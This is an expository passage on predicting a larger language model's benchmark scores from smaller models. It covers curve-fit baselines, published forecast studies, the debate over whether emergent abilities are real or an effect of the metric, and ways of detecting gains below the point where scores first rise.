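Caballero and colleagues also tested how early a break becomes visible. They trained small models to add four-digit numbers, averaging more than 1,000 runs at each amount of training data. Performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples, but they could forecast the rest of the curve only once they had data from runs with at least 720 examples. Even with noiseless simulated data, they needed points up to about 415. They conclude that there is currently no way to extrapolate past a sufficiently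 sharp break that lies well beyond the fitted data.

Broken curves are also hard to fit, because the one-break formula has six constants and the developer has only four scores. Using published GPT-3 results, Caballero and colleagues could forecast the largest model's score from seven smaller models on some tasks. On many others, scores varied so much from run to run that a forecast would have needed considerably more than seven model sizes.

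### Learning from other curves

A forecaster can avoid choosing a formula by training a model on many past curves. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a neural network of 19.5 million parameters. The data are 9,504 accuracy curves from 144 DataDecide training runs, each scored on 66 tasks. The runs cover six model sizes and 24 bodies of text. The network receives a model's accuracy at past checkpoints, the amount of compute between them, and the probabilities that the latest checkpoint assigns to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. It returns five quantiles of future accuracy, so each forecast comes with a range.

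Hu and colleagues tested the network on runs with a new random seed, on a body of text left out of its training, and on other model families, including Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. After seeing the first 20 per cent of each run, the network predicted accuracy over the remainder with an average error of 1.99 points. Logistic curves that predict accuracy from loss had an average error of 3.56 points, even though they used the true future loss. When Hu and colleagues withheld 13 of the tasks during training, the network still predicted accuracy on those tasks better than logistic curves fitted to them directly.

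About 90 per cent of the improvement over the logistic curves came from replacing the fixed formula with a network that takes past accuracies as input, and the rest came from the token probabilities. This suggests that accuracy curves share many regularities that a forecaster can use without a theory of the individual task.

The developer could not use this network as a baseline, because it needs data from the first fifth of the withheld model's run, and the developer makes the forecast before that run begins. A suitable version would predict a larger model's final score from the final scores of several small models, but Hu and colleagues did not train one.

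### Fixing the baseline before the test

The administrator should commit to the baseline before anyone can evaluate the larger model. The commitment should specify the curve, its floor and ceiling, the scores to leave out, the measure of error to minimise and the fitting program, because fitting the same logistic curve in two ways gave forecasts of 55.2 and 58.5. Researchers worked in this order in *Predict before you train (2026)*, a study of models for particle physics. They fitted a loss law to runs of up to 3 × 10^18 FLOP, then trained the five larger models that tested it. The law's predictions were within 1 per cent of the measured losses.

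Several baselines are better than one, because each rules out a different easy way of being right. A forecaster who beats "no change" but does worse than the logistic curve may have known only that accuracy would rise. The administrator should still name one baseline in advance as the main comparison. Requiring a forecaster to beat whichever baseline turns out to be closest would be too harsh, since with enough curves one will be nearly right by luck.

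To choose the main baseline, the administrator can withhold the largest model already available and see which method best predicts its score from the smaller ones. In the middle column of the table, the power law of Krajewski and colleagues comes closest, predicting 39.7 per cent against the actual 41. The administrator would then refit it to all four models and use its forecast of 49.7 per cent as the baseline. One task is weak evidence, so it would be better to repeat the test on other benchmarks. Caballero and colleagues recommend the same procedure for choosing the number of breaks in a broken curve. The results of Krajewski and colleagues suggest it is safer than choosing the method with the closest fit. Broken curves fitted their smaller models more closely than the power law did, but had an average error of 2.0 points on the larger ones, against 1.5 for the power law.

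Each baseline also needs an uncertainty interval, so that a judge can tell a real improvement from one that might be noise. Yet *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most existing methods give only a single best estimate. For a straight line, the standard formula gives an 80 per cent interval of about 38 to 51 per cent in the example, which excludes both logistic forecasts. This interval is too narrow because the formula assumes that accuracy follows a straight line. A better interval would also reflect how far the method has missed on past withheld models. Intervals need testing too. Hu and colleagues' 80 per cent intervals contained the true accuracy 77.6 per cent of the time.

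One baseline should use the typical shape of other tasks' curves. A simple version needs no neural network. For each earlier four-choice benchmark run on the same model family, the administrator finds the model that scored closest to 41 per cent and records how many points the next tenfold increase in compute added. The forecast is 41 plus the median gain, and the spread of the gains gives the interval. A forecaster who beats this baseline has probably used something specific to the new task. Hu and colleagues also included a cruder baseline that always predicts a task's average accuracy in the training data. It did worse than every other method overall, but on MMLU its error was 3.9 points, against 3.6 for logistic curves and 4.0 for broken ones.

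### When a curve contains a hypothesis

A trend baseline is meant to extrapolate scores without explaining why they change, but some choices in fitting the curve build in an explanation. The logistic forecasts in the table assume that accuracy will eventually approach 100 per cent. With a ceiling of 50 per cent, the curve fits the four scores better, and the log-odds forecast falls from 58.5 to 46.4 per cent. Someone might choose that ceiling because they think the models are learning to rule out two of the four options but cannot tell the remaining two apart, which is a mechanistic hypothesis.

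The 25 per cent floor also comes from knowledge of the task, but anyone can work it out from the number of options. The 50 per cent ceiling depends on a claim about what the models have learned, which the forecaster could check by looking at which wrong answers the models choose. If the claim is right, the two weak options should become rare among the errors as the models grow.

Hinted scaling laws assume that, above the floor, a given amount of help is equivalent to a fixed increase in the logarithm of compute at every scale. This is plausible if larger models succeed because they can complete more of the solution by themselves, but less so if small models cannot use the hints at all. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that, on a set of school mathematics problems, models in one family trained with less than 10^22 FLOP scored at most 12 per cent even when given the whole solution except the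 final answer.

The location of a break can reveal more than any other choice about what a forecast is based on. If the break lies within the range of the small models, a fitting program can find it from their scores, and the curve remains a trend baseline. If a forecaster puts a sharp break at 3 × 10^22 FLOP, beyond every model shown, they cannot have got that location from the scores. They may have borrowed it from another task or model family, which is still extrapolation from a wider set of curves. Or they may have a reason to expect models of about that size to begin solving the task in a new way.

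An administrator can keep the two kinds of forecast separate by having a program set every constant in the baseline, using a rule stated in advance. Anyone who sets a ceiling or a break by hand should enter the test as a forecaster and record their reason. Krajewski and colleagues say they have no mechanistic account of why their formula works, so its success is evidence of a regularity but not of what causes it.

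## How well curve fits have predicted larger models

The six baselines in the last example gave forecasts from 41 to 58.5 per cent for the same model. Such baselines are harder to beat if they are usually accurate, and researchers have published a fair number of attempts to predict a larger model's results from smaller models. These studies measure the scale gap between the smaller and larger models in different ways. Some divide the larger model's compute by the combined compute of all the smaller runs, which understates the gap. The gaps below are based on parameters and tokens where a study gives them.

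### Loss

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own code that was not in the training data. It fitted a power law with an irreducible loss term to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. OpenAI calls the forecast highly accurate and shows the match on a graph, but gives no numerical error. It also kept GPT-4's size, compute and training data secret, so nobody outside the company can repeat the fit.

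*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) gives enough detail for others to check its results. The team trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text. They fitted their law for loss to only five runs, the largest with 411 million parameters. It predicted loss to within 0.7 per cent for both a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens and a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens. The scale gaps were about 370 and 280. For the developer's 10^23 FLOP model, an error of 0.7 per cent would be about 0.014, an eighth of the improvement that the loss law predicts over the 10^22 FLOP model.

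The 1.4-billion-parameter model was a demanding test because it was trained on 640 tokens per parameter, twice as many as any model used in the fit. Gadre and colleagues also looked for conditions where their law would fail. Runs with only 5 tokens per parameter did not follow the trend. For models trained on C4, a collection of filtered English web text, the law often predicted loss on computer code badly, but it predicted loss on German well.

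### Coding problems and exam questions

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, it fitted a power law in compute to the average logarithm of the pass rate (the share of a model's attempts that solve a problem). It registered the predictions before GPT-4's training ended, using only information available before training began.

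The published graph covers the third-easiest group of problems, where OpenAI describes the forecast as very accurate. OpenAI reports that the other five forecasts were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI does not state by how much.

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's log pass rate is one of the closest to a prediction evaluation among forecasts made before a large model's results were known. But OpenAI chose to forecast log pass rate, which suits curve fitting because it clearly separates a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts from one that solves it once in a thousand, even though both would usually fail on a single try. The method requires every small model to solve every problem at least once, given enough attempts, and OpenAI fitted only the problems and models for which this holds. The forecasts therefore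 exclude problems that the small models could not solve at all, which are often the ones a developer would most like to know about. OpenAI also reports that performance on one task, Hindsight Neglect, got worse with size among smaller models, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

An outside forecaster did less well on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. According to *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions*, the forecaster predicted GPT-4's loss, then used that to predict an MMLU score of 79.4 per cent. GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent, 7 points above the forecast. The previous record was 75.2 per cent, so a forecast of no progress would have missed by 11.2 points.

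### Averages and single tasks

Gadre and colleagues also used their loss forecast to predict the average error rate on 17 tasks. The five small runs were not enough for this, so they added a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which reduced the scale gap with the 6.9-billion-parameter model to about 24. The predicted average was within 0.05 per cent of the true one for models trained on the RedPajama collection, 0.14 per cent for C4 and 2.9 per cent for RefinedWeb. Without the extra model, the RedPajama forecast was off by 10.6 per cent.

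Forecasts for single tasks were far worse. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, they missed the error rate by 26, 80 and 82 per cent of its actual value, depending on the training data. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, they missed by 5 to 29 per cent. For a model that answers 30 per cent of questions wrongly, a miss of 80 per cent is 24 percentage points.

Averaging helps because errors on different tasks partly cancel. If forecasts for single tasks were typically off by 20 per cent, and the errors were independent, the average over 17 tasks would be off by about 5 per cent. An error of 0.05 per cent is therefore probably partly luck. The 3.6 per cent error that Gadre and colleagues report for the heavily trained 1.4-billion-parameter model is probably more typical.

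*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* reports predictions of performance on individual tasks. The researchers trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. They used the ladder to predict two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. These took about 80 and 200 times as much training compute as the largest ladder run. The whole ladder used about 1 per cent of the two larger models' combined compute.

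The method first predicts a loss from the model's scale, then predicts accuracy from that loss. The main version uses the task loss, the model's loss on the correct answers to the task's questions. An alternative uses the loss on C4. The table gives the error of each forecast in percentage points.

| Task | Questions | Task loss, 7B model | Task loss, 13B model | C4 loss, 7B model | C4 loss, 13B model |
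|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 500 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
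| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

Predictions from the task loss are within about 2 points on four tasks but miss by 8 to 11 on the two ARC sets. With the C4 loss, the ARC errors almost disappear, but the errors on HellaSwag and Social IQa grow. Choosing the better loss for each task after seeing the results would cut the average error from 3.8 to 1.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from about 4.2 to 2.1 for the larger one. The researchers recommend the task loss as a general rule, so they don't report their accuracy this way, but the difference shows how much a baseline could gain from hindsight.

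The ARC-Challenge forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model was about 51 per cent, and the model scored about 62. The fitted constants suggest why the forecast was too low. Model size contributes a term A/N^a to the loss, as in the loss law, and by 7 billion parameters this term had fallen to about 0.01 for ARC-Challenge, compared with about 0.21 for MMLU. The ARC-Challenge fit therefore implied that increasing model size further would bring almost no improvement, which was wrong.

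The researchers link the bad forecasts to noise. Across ten tasks, the variation in a task's loss over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with the error of the second step, which predicts accuracy from loss. The ten include two tasks that the main results leave out for being noisy. One of them, Winogrande, has both the most variable loss and by far the largest error, and without it the published values give a correlation of only about 0.33. Noise between checkpoints may still be a useful warning sign, but nine tasks are too few to show how reliable it is. Noise in the score also can't explain the miss on ARC-Challenge, because accuracy there had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points across the same ten checkpoints.

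The ladder's HellaSwag forecast was among its most accurate, while Gadre and colleagues' was among their least accurate, even though the ladder extrapolated across a wider gap in scale. The ladder's largest fitted model used about eight times as much compute as Gadre and colleagues' largest, so it was probably further up the HellaSwag curve. The ladder also used the task's own loss and some 1,400 checkpoints for its second step. The two studies don't show which of these differences mattered most, but they do show that the scale gap alone doesn't determine how hard a forecast is.

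For a fixed target, though, a wider gap usually increases the error. When the researchers cut the ladder back to 0.1 per cent of the 7-billion-parameter model's compute, the relative error on MMLU grew from 1.3 to about 12 per cent. They also used the full ladder to predict a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, a gap of nearly 600-fold. Errors were larger overall but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

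The task format also matters. In all these forecasts, the model's answer is the option whose text it gives the highest probability. When the ladder models are instead given all the options and must reply with a letter, they score near chance on standard benchmarks such as MMLU. To forecast MMLU in that format, the researchers had to use checkpoints from the larger models' own runs, up to halfway through training for the 7-billion-parameter model and a quarter of the way for the other. Those forecasts were within 0.4 points of the actual scores, but this method cannot produce a forecast before the larger model's run begins.

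Meta's forecast for its Llama 3 models also used the loss on correct answers as an intermediate step. According to the ladder study, Meta related training compute to that loss and the loss to accuracy, but only for one benchmark, ARC-Challenge. It first had to find the best model size for each compute budget, which the ladder avoids by using fixed sizes. The two links in the table give errors of 0.9 and 10.4 points on ARC-Challenge for the same model, so even a very good forecast on that benchmark would be little evidence of how well the method works elsewhere.

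Accuracy on multiple-choice tasks is hard to predict partly because it depends on how much probability a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). When the ladder researchers tried a loss that takes wrong answers into account, the forecasts improved for CommonsenseQA, Social IQa and OpenBookQA, but the error on MMLU rose to 9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 10.4 for the larger one.

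### How many tasks follow a smooth curve

Gadre and colleagues averaged results over 17 tasks from a set of 46. They kept a task only if at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance. This rule is legitimate because an administrator could apply it before seeing any larger model, but the resulting forecasts do not cover tasks on which small models still score close to chance.

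In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) went back to all 46 tasks and plotted performance on each against the models' loss. Only 18 tasks (39 per cent) improved smoothly, following a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They sorted the other 28 into five groups: tasks where performance got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, was too noisy to read, showed no trend, or stayed low and then improved abruptly. CommonsenseQA changed direction even though it had passed the filter for the 17.

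The two papers have nearly opposite titles but use the same models and tasks. Gadre and colleagues predicted an average over selected tasks, while Lourie, Hu and Cho looked at every task separately. Their 39 per cent is the share of tasks with a smooth trend. They did not withhold a larger model for each task and measure the error, and a logistic curve might forecast some of the tasks with abrupt improvements quite well, provided the small models had already begun to improve. A developer who picks a benchmark without looking at the small models' scores should probably not expect a smooth trend. If those scores show a clear trend, the developer can probably extrapolate with more confidence, though CommonsenseQA shows that a score above chance is not enough.

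A smooth trend in one set-up may also disappear in another. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks used both by Gadre and colleagues and in DataDecide, the model family with 25 training sets. Three tasks showed different trends in the two sources. CommonsenseQA had a clean trend in DataDecide, where the questions offered more answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had no visible trend in DataDecide because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. MMLU improved in both, but the noise and the shape of the curve differed. An administrator therefore cannot rely on someone else's finding that a benchmark scales well, and should include some very small models so that the range of losses is wide enough to show a trend.

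The text used to measure loss matters too. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on RedPajama with models trained on C4. Among models with the same loss on C4, those trained on RedPajama looked better on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. The order reversed when they measured loss on code in 100 programming languages instead. A scale split with fixed training data avoids this reversal because it has no second training set to compare. The choice of text may still affect the shape of the curve, so the administrator should name that text when committing to a baseline.

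### Forecasts that borrow from other models

A single model family rarely has more than a handful of sizes, so Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) combine 77 public models from 21 families in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. The families turn compute into ability at very different rates, so the models do not fall on one curve when plotted against compute. The researchers therefore look for a better scale in the models' benchmark scores.

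The researchers begin with a table of every model's scores on eight common benchmarks. They then use principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted sums of these scores that capture most of the differences between models. Three sums capture about 97 per cent of the variation, and the first alone captures nearly 80 per cent. The first is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, and the researchers interpret it as general ability. The second gives most weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly to programming. Within a model family, the first sum rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Finally, they fit a logistic curve that predicts the score on a new task from the three sums.

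To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP) and withheld 30 stronger ones. The largest withheld model with known compute used 75 times as much. The three sums gave much better forecasts than training compute did on four tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection contributed by many researchers. Earlier work had classed all four tasks as emergent. For the two arithmetic tasks, the researchers lowered the compute cut-off to a quarter of its usual value because the fitted set otherwise included so many near-perfect models that the forecast was trivial. They also used weaker models' results on multi-step agent tasks to predict those of GPT-4 and Claude 2.

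Ruan and colleagues published their fitted equations in May 2024 and promised to check them on later models. By 1 September they had checked them on 20 new models from eight families, including Llama-3.1-405B, the largest open Llama model at the time. The equations again predicted performance better than curves based on training compute. They were less accurate for school mathematics problems with a plain prompt, where Ruan and colleagues describe the forecasts as "a bit off" but in line with the general trend.

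This is good evidence that a model's score on one task is predictable from its scores on others, but it doesn't show that anyone could have forecast Llama-3.1-405B before it existed, because the equations require the new model's own results on the standard benchmarks. The comparison with training compute is uneven for the same reason, since a forecaster with only a compute figure has seen none of the larger model's scores. The developer with the 10^23 FLOP model would first have to forecast the larger model's benchmark scores from compute, and errors in those forecasts would carry over into the final one. An administrator could still use the method for a second forecast, after revealing the larger model's scores on ordinary benchmarks but not on the test task.

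Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities*, show how much the choice of split between training and test data can inflate a forecast's apparent accuracy. They gathered 56,143 results from BIG-bench, covering 313 tasks and 51 models from six families. They then trained several statistical methods to predict the score from the model family, the number of parameters, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt.

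When Ye and colleagues withheld results at random, the best methods explained more than 95 per cent of the variance in scores (an R² above 0.95). A random split is an easy test because a method that has to predict a model's score on a task with two worked examples may have already seen that model's scores on the same task with one and with three. They therefore tried a series of harder splits, and accuracy fell at each stage. In the hardest, they withheld every result for certain model families, at all sizes, on certain tasks. R² fell to 0.86, so the unexplained share of the variance nearly tripled, from about 5 to 14 per cent. If the scores in the two tests were equally spread out, the typical error would be about two-thirds larger.

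Neither figure comes from a split by scale. Even with a random split, the scores of larger models were harder to predict than those of smaller ones. A forecaster predicting the scores of a model larger than any in the data will probably do worse than the 95 per cent suggests, because the method can no longer interpolate between sizes.

A high R² is also easy to get here, because R² compares a forecast with the average score over all results, and knowing which tasks are easy is enough to beat that average by a wide margin. The best methods' typical error was just under 5 points. In the developer's first example, a tenfold increase in compute raised the score by only 5 points.

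The predictor could anticipate some sudden improvements. Modified arithmetic, a task known for them, was among the five most predictable tasks in the random split. Ye and colleagues suspect that the training data included the same jump in other models, or with a different number of worked examples. The method is still useful as a baseline, but it can predict a jump without explaining why it occurs.

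### Where the trend is already hard to beat

Forecasters have the least room to improve on curve fits when predicting loss. For a fixed training recipe and text similar to the training data, a curve can predict loss to within 1 per cent across a roughly 300-fold gap in scale. OpenAI's result suggests that a developer with full control of its training runs can predict loss across much wider gaps. Because curves are already so accurate, a forecaster who correctly understood what the model learns would have trouble showing it by predicting loss.

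A curve fit to an average over many tasks is nearly as hard to beat, as long as the largest model shown is not too small. The average is also a poor test of a mechanistic hypothesis. If a forecaster correctly predicts a 20-point fall on one of 17 tasks where the trend implies no change, that fall lowers the average by only 1.2 points.

Among single tasks, the trend is most accurate on large benchmarks where the small models already score well above chance. The ladder came within about 2 points on MMLU and HellaSwag at gaps of 80 and 200. The newer methods of Krajewski, Hu and their colleagues had average errors of about 2 points or less, although Hu's method requires early results from the run it predicts. On tasks like these, a better forecast could reduce the error by perhaps a point or two, which may be no more than the variation between late checkpoints that *Signal and Noise* reports.

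The trend is a much weaker predictor on small or noisy benchmarks, on tasks where small models still score at chance (unless hints can raise their scores), and on tasks where performance changes direction as models get larger. A mechanistic forecast has more room to improve on the trend in these cases, but a large improvement over a poor baseline may not be due to the mechanism. On ARC-Challenge, for example, a forecaster could have beaten the ladder's main forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model by more than 9 points by replacing the task loss with the loss on C4.

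## Sudden gains with scale and the dispute over emergent abilities

When every small model scores at chance on a task, a curve fitted to their scores is little help in predicting how a larger model will do. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which smaller models scored at chance and a larger one did well. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and conclude that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

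GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of two- and three-digit arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models did until about 10^23. On MMLU, models from three families averaged no better than guessing at about 10^22 FLOP or less, but did substantially better at 3 to 5 × 10^23. Wei and colleagues also count techniques that help only large models as emergent. Asking LaMDA for intermediate reasoning steps before its answer began to help at about 10^23 FLOP. Instruction finetuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions) worsened the performance of models trained with 7 × 10^21 FLOP or less.

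A flat curve across small models is compatible with very different scores on larger ones. Suppose the developer's three models all score about 25 per cent on a four-option benchmark of 1,000 questions. Two equally steep logistic curves, one with its midpoint at 10^24 FLOP and the other at 10^26, could give the 10^22 FLOP model 26.3 and 25.0 per cent, a difference smaller than the standard error of 1.4 points. At 10^23 FLOP the curves give 34 and 25 per cent, and at 10^24 they give 62.5 and 26.

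Explanations for why performance has not improved with scale can also be wrong. Wei and colleagues recount that the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be responsible, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. A forecaster who relied on the suggested explanation would have wrongly predicted that PaLM would fail.

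A forecaster also cannot safely apply a threshold from one model family to another. Wei and colleagues count 14 BIG-bench tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance but LaMDA and GPT-3 models with more than twice as many parameters and more training compute did not.

### How a metric can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets an answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. The table applies this formula to the developer's models, assuming they get 70, 80, 90 and 95 per cent of tokens right.

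| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens right (%) | All 10 tokens right (%) | All 30 tokens right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 70 | 2.8 | 0.002 |
| 10^21 | 80 | 10.7 | 0.12 |
| 10^22 | 90 | 34.9 | 4.2 |
| 10^23 | 95 | 59.9 | 21.5 |

Accuracy per token rises steadily, and the rise slows at the end. But on 100 questions with 30-token answers, the models would typically get 0, 0, 4 and 21 right, which looks like a sudden gain. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent, but they find that assuming independence reproduces the general shape of the published jumps.

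Changing the metric does not guarantee a good forecast. A straight line through the first three 10-token scores predicts 48 per cent for the 10^23 FLOP model, which is 12 points too low. A straight line through the per-token scores of 70, 80 and 90 per cent does worse, because it predicts 100 per cent per token and therefore a perfect score on the task. Schaeffer and colleagues assume in their illustration that the negative log-probability of the right token falls as a power of model size. A similar power law, fitted to the first three models using compute instead of model size, predicts 94.2 per cent per token and 54.9 per cent on the 10-token task, 5 points below the actual score.

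In this idealised case, the forecaster can get the same 54.9 per cent without per-token scores by fitting a power law to the negative logarithm of the exact-match rate, because the negative logarithm of p^10 is ten times that of p. This is Krajewski and colleagues' formula for a task on which guessing scores zero. Per-token scores are much more useful on the 30-token task, where the smallest model would need about 44,000 questions, on average, to get one completely right.

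Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. As the models got larger, accuracy jumped for answers of four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which gives credit for partly correct answers, performance improved smoothly. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model sometimes got the whole answer right. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as p^L implies.

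"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" looked for jumps across BIG-bench using a score that divides the total change in performance by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. For the models in the table, this score is 2.5 for tokens right and 5.2 for 30-token answers. At most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. In a separate, hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, more than 92 per cent appeared under one of two metrics: exact match, and whether the model gave its highest probability to the correct option. The strength of this evidence depends on how often BIG-bench uses those metrics, because any metric used on most tasks would also account for most jumps.

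In a more direct test, researchers took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had shown jumps and rescored its performance with the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities that a model gives to the options. The jumps disappeared. The researchers also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing suitable metrics.

### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress. On six emergent BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers improved even among small models whose scores had barely moved. But they couldn't tell from the loss when the scores would rise. They also noted that jumps occur on classification tasks, where the model does not have to produce a long answer without a mistake.

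A smooth metric may also measure the wrong thing. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) objects that token edit distance, as the paper describes it, ignores the place value of digits. If the right answer is 21, the metric scores 31 and 22 as equally wrong, although 31 is off by 10 and 22 by 1. A model's score can therefore improve steadily without the model getting steadily better at addition.

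Some jumps remain even when researchers score answers continuously. Du and colleagues tested checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam benchmark in Chinese, using accuracy, the probability of the correct option, and the Brier score. All three began to improve only once the loss fell below a threshold. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Du and colleagues therefore define an emergent ability as one that appears in models with lower loss but not in those with higher loss. Snell, Wallace and colleagues likewise found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that performance on MMLU and CommonsenseQA still improved abruptly when they measured the probability of the correct answer. They add that the outcome people care about is often all-or-nothing. For example, a nearly correct program may not run.

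It is unknown what share of emergent abilities would still look emergent under a smoother score. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, cite Schaeffer and colleagues for the claim that 8 per cent of the BIG-bench cases remain emergent. However, Schaeffer's figure shows only that up to 8 per cent appeared under metrics other than the two most common ones, not that those cases would remain emergent under a smoother score. Among more recent reviews, *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that metrics explain some jumps but not all, and that which jumps reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms is still an open question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are, and do not yet know whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

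### From log-probability to multiple-choice accuracy

Even when accuracy does not jump, a score for the right answer that changes smoothly with scale may not be enough to predict accuracy. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced where predictability is lost. Across five model families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, they measured how closely each question's score followed training compute at every step in calculating accuracy.

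The calculation starts with the log-probability that the model gives to the text of the right answer. On ARC-Challenge, about 90 per cent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 between this number and compute. The next step turns the log-probability into an ordinary probability, which leaves the ranking of the models unchanged. Then the calculation divides by the total probability of all the available options:

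share of the right answer = p(right) / [p(right) + sum of p(wrong)]

After this step, only about 40 per cent of the questions still had a correlation above 0.75. Finally, accuracy scores the model 1 if the right answer has the largest share and 0 otherwise, which weakened the correlation further. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score did not restore the correlation, because the Brier score also depends on the wrong options. A smooth metric can therefore remove a sudden jump in scores and still be hard to forecast.

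The researchers give the example of a model that assigns the right answer a probability of 0.4. The model is right if it divides the other 0.6 evenly among three wrong answers, giving each 0.2, but wrong if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. Scaling up can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. For example, a small model might give the right answer 0.001 and its strongest rival 0.0008, while a larger model gives them 0.01 and 0.02. The larger model gets the question wrong even though it gives the right answer ten times the probability.

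This is a realistic worry, because the probabilities of right and wrong answers tended to rise together with compute. A plausible reason is that, as models grow, they learn what sort of text could be an answer before they learn which answer is correct. But for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on wrong ones still varied by several orders of magnitude. These variations don't cancel out over many questions, because a shift of probability between two wrong answers matters only if one of them can overtake the right answer.

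Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong answer on each question, but leave open whether such trends would extrapolate well. A forecaster with an explanation for why models give particular wrong answers might need less data. For example, someone who suspects that models tend to give answers based on a common misconception could predict which wrong answer will gain probability, and on which questions.

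### Finding a signal below the threshold

Another way to forecast a jump is to measure the small models more finely. The method in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) keeps sampling answers to a question until the model has passed a fixed number of times, usually once or twice. If the model needs K samples to pass r times, its estimated success rate is r/K. With a limit of 100,000 samples per question, this method can detect success rates of around one in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

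The researchers trained two series of models on different mixtures of code and text, with 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted the following formula to models of 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and used it to predict the success rate of a 2.4-billion-parameter model:

success rate = exp(−c / N^α)

Here N is the number of parameters, and c and α are fitted constants. The formula follows from assuming that the loss on every token of the right answer falls towards zero at the same rate, so it has the same form as the power law in the 10-token example. The researchers fitted it both to each task's average and to each question separately, using the loss on the right answer to help with the hardest questions.

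| Task | Actual success rate (%) | Forecast from the task average (%) | Forecast from separate questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99 | 6.55 | 5.99 |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28 | 5.19 | 4.40 |
| Date Understanding | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Emoji Movie | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

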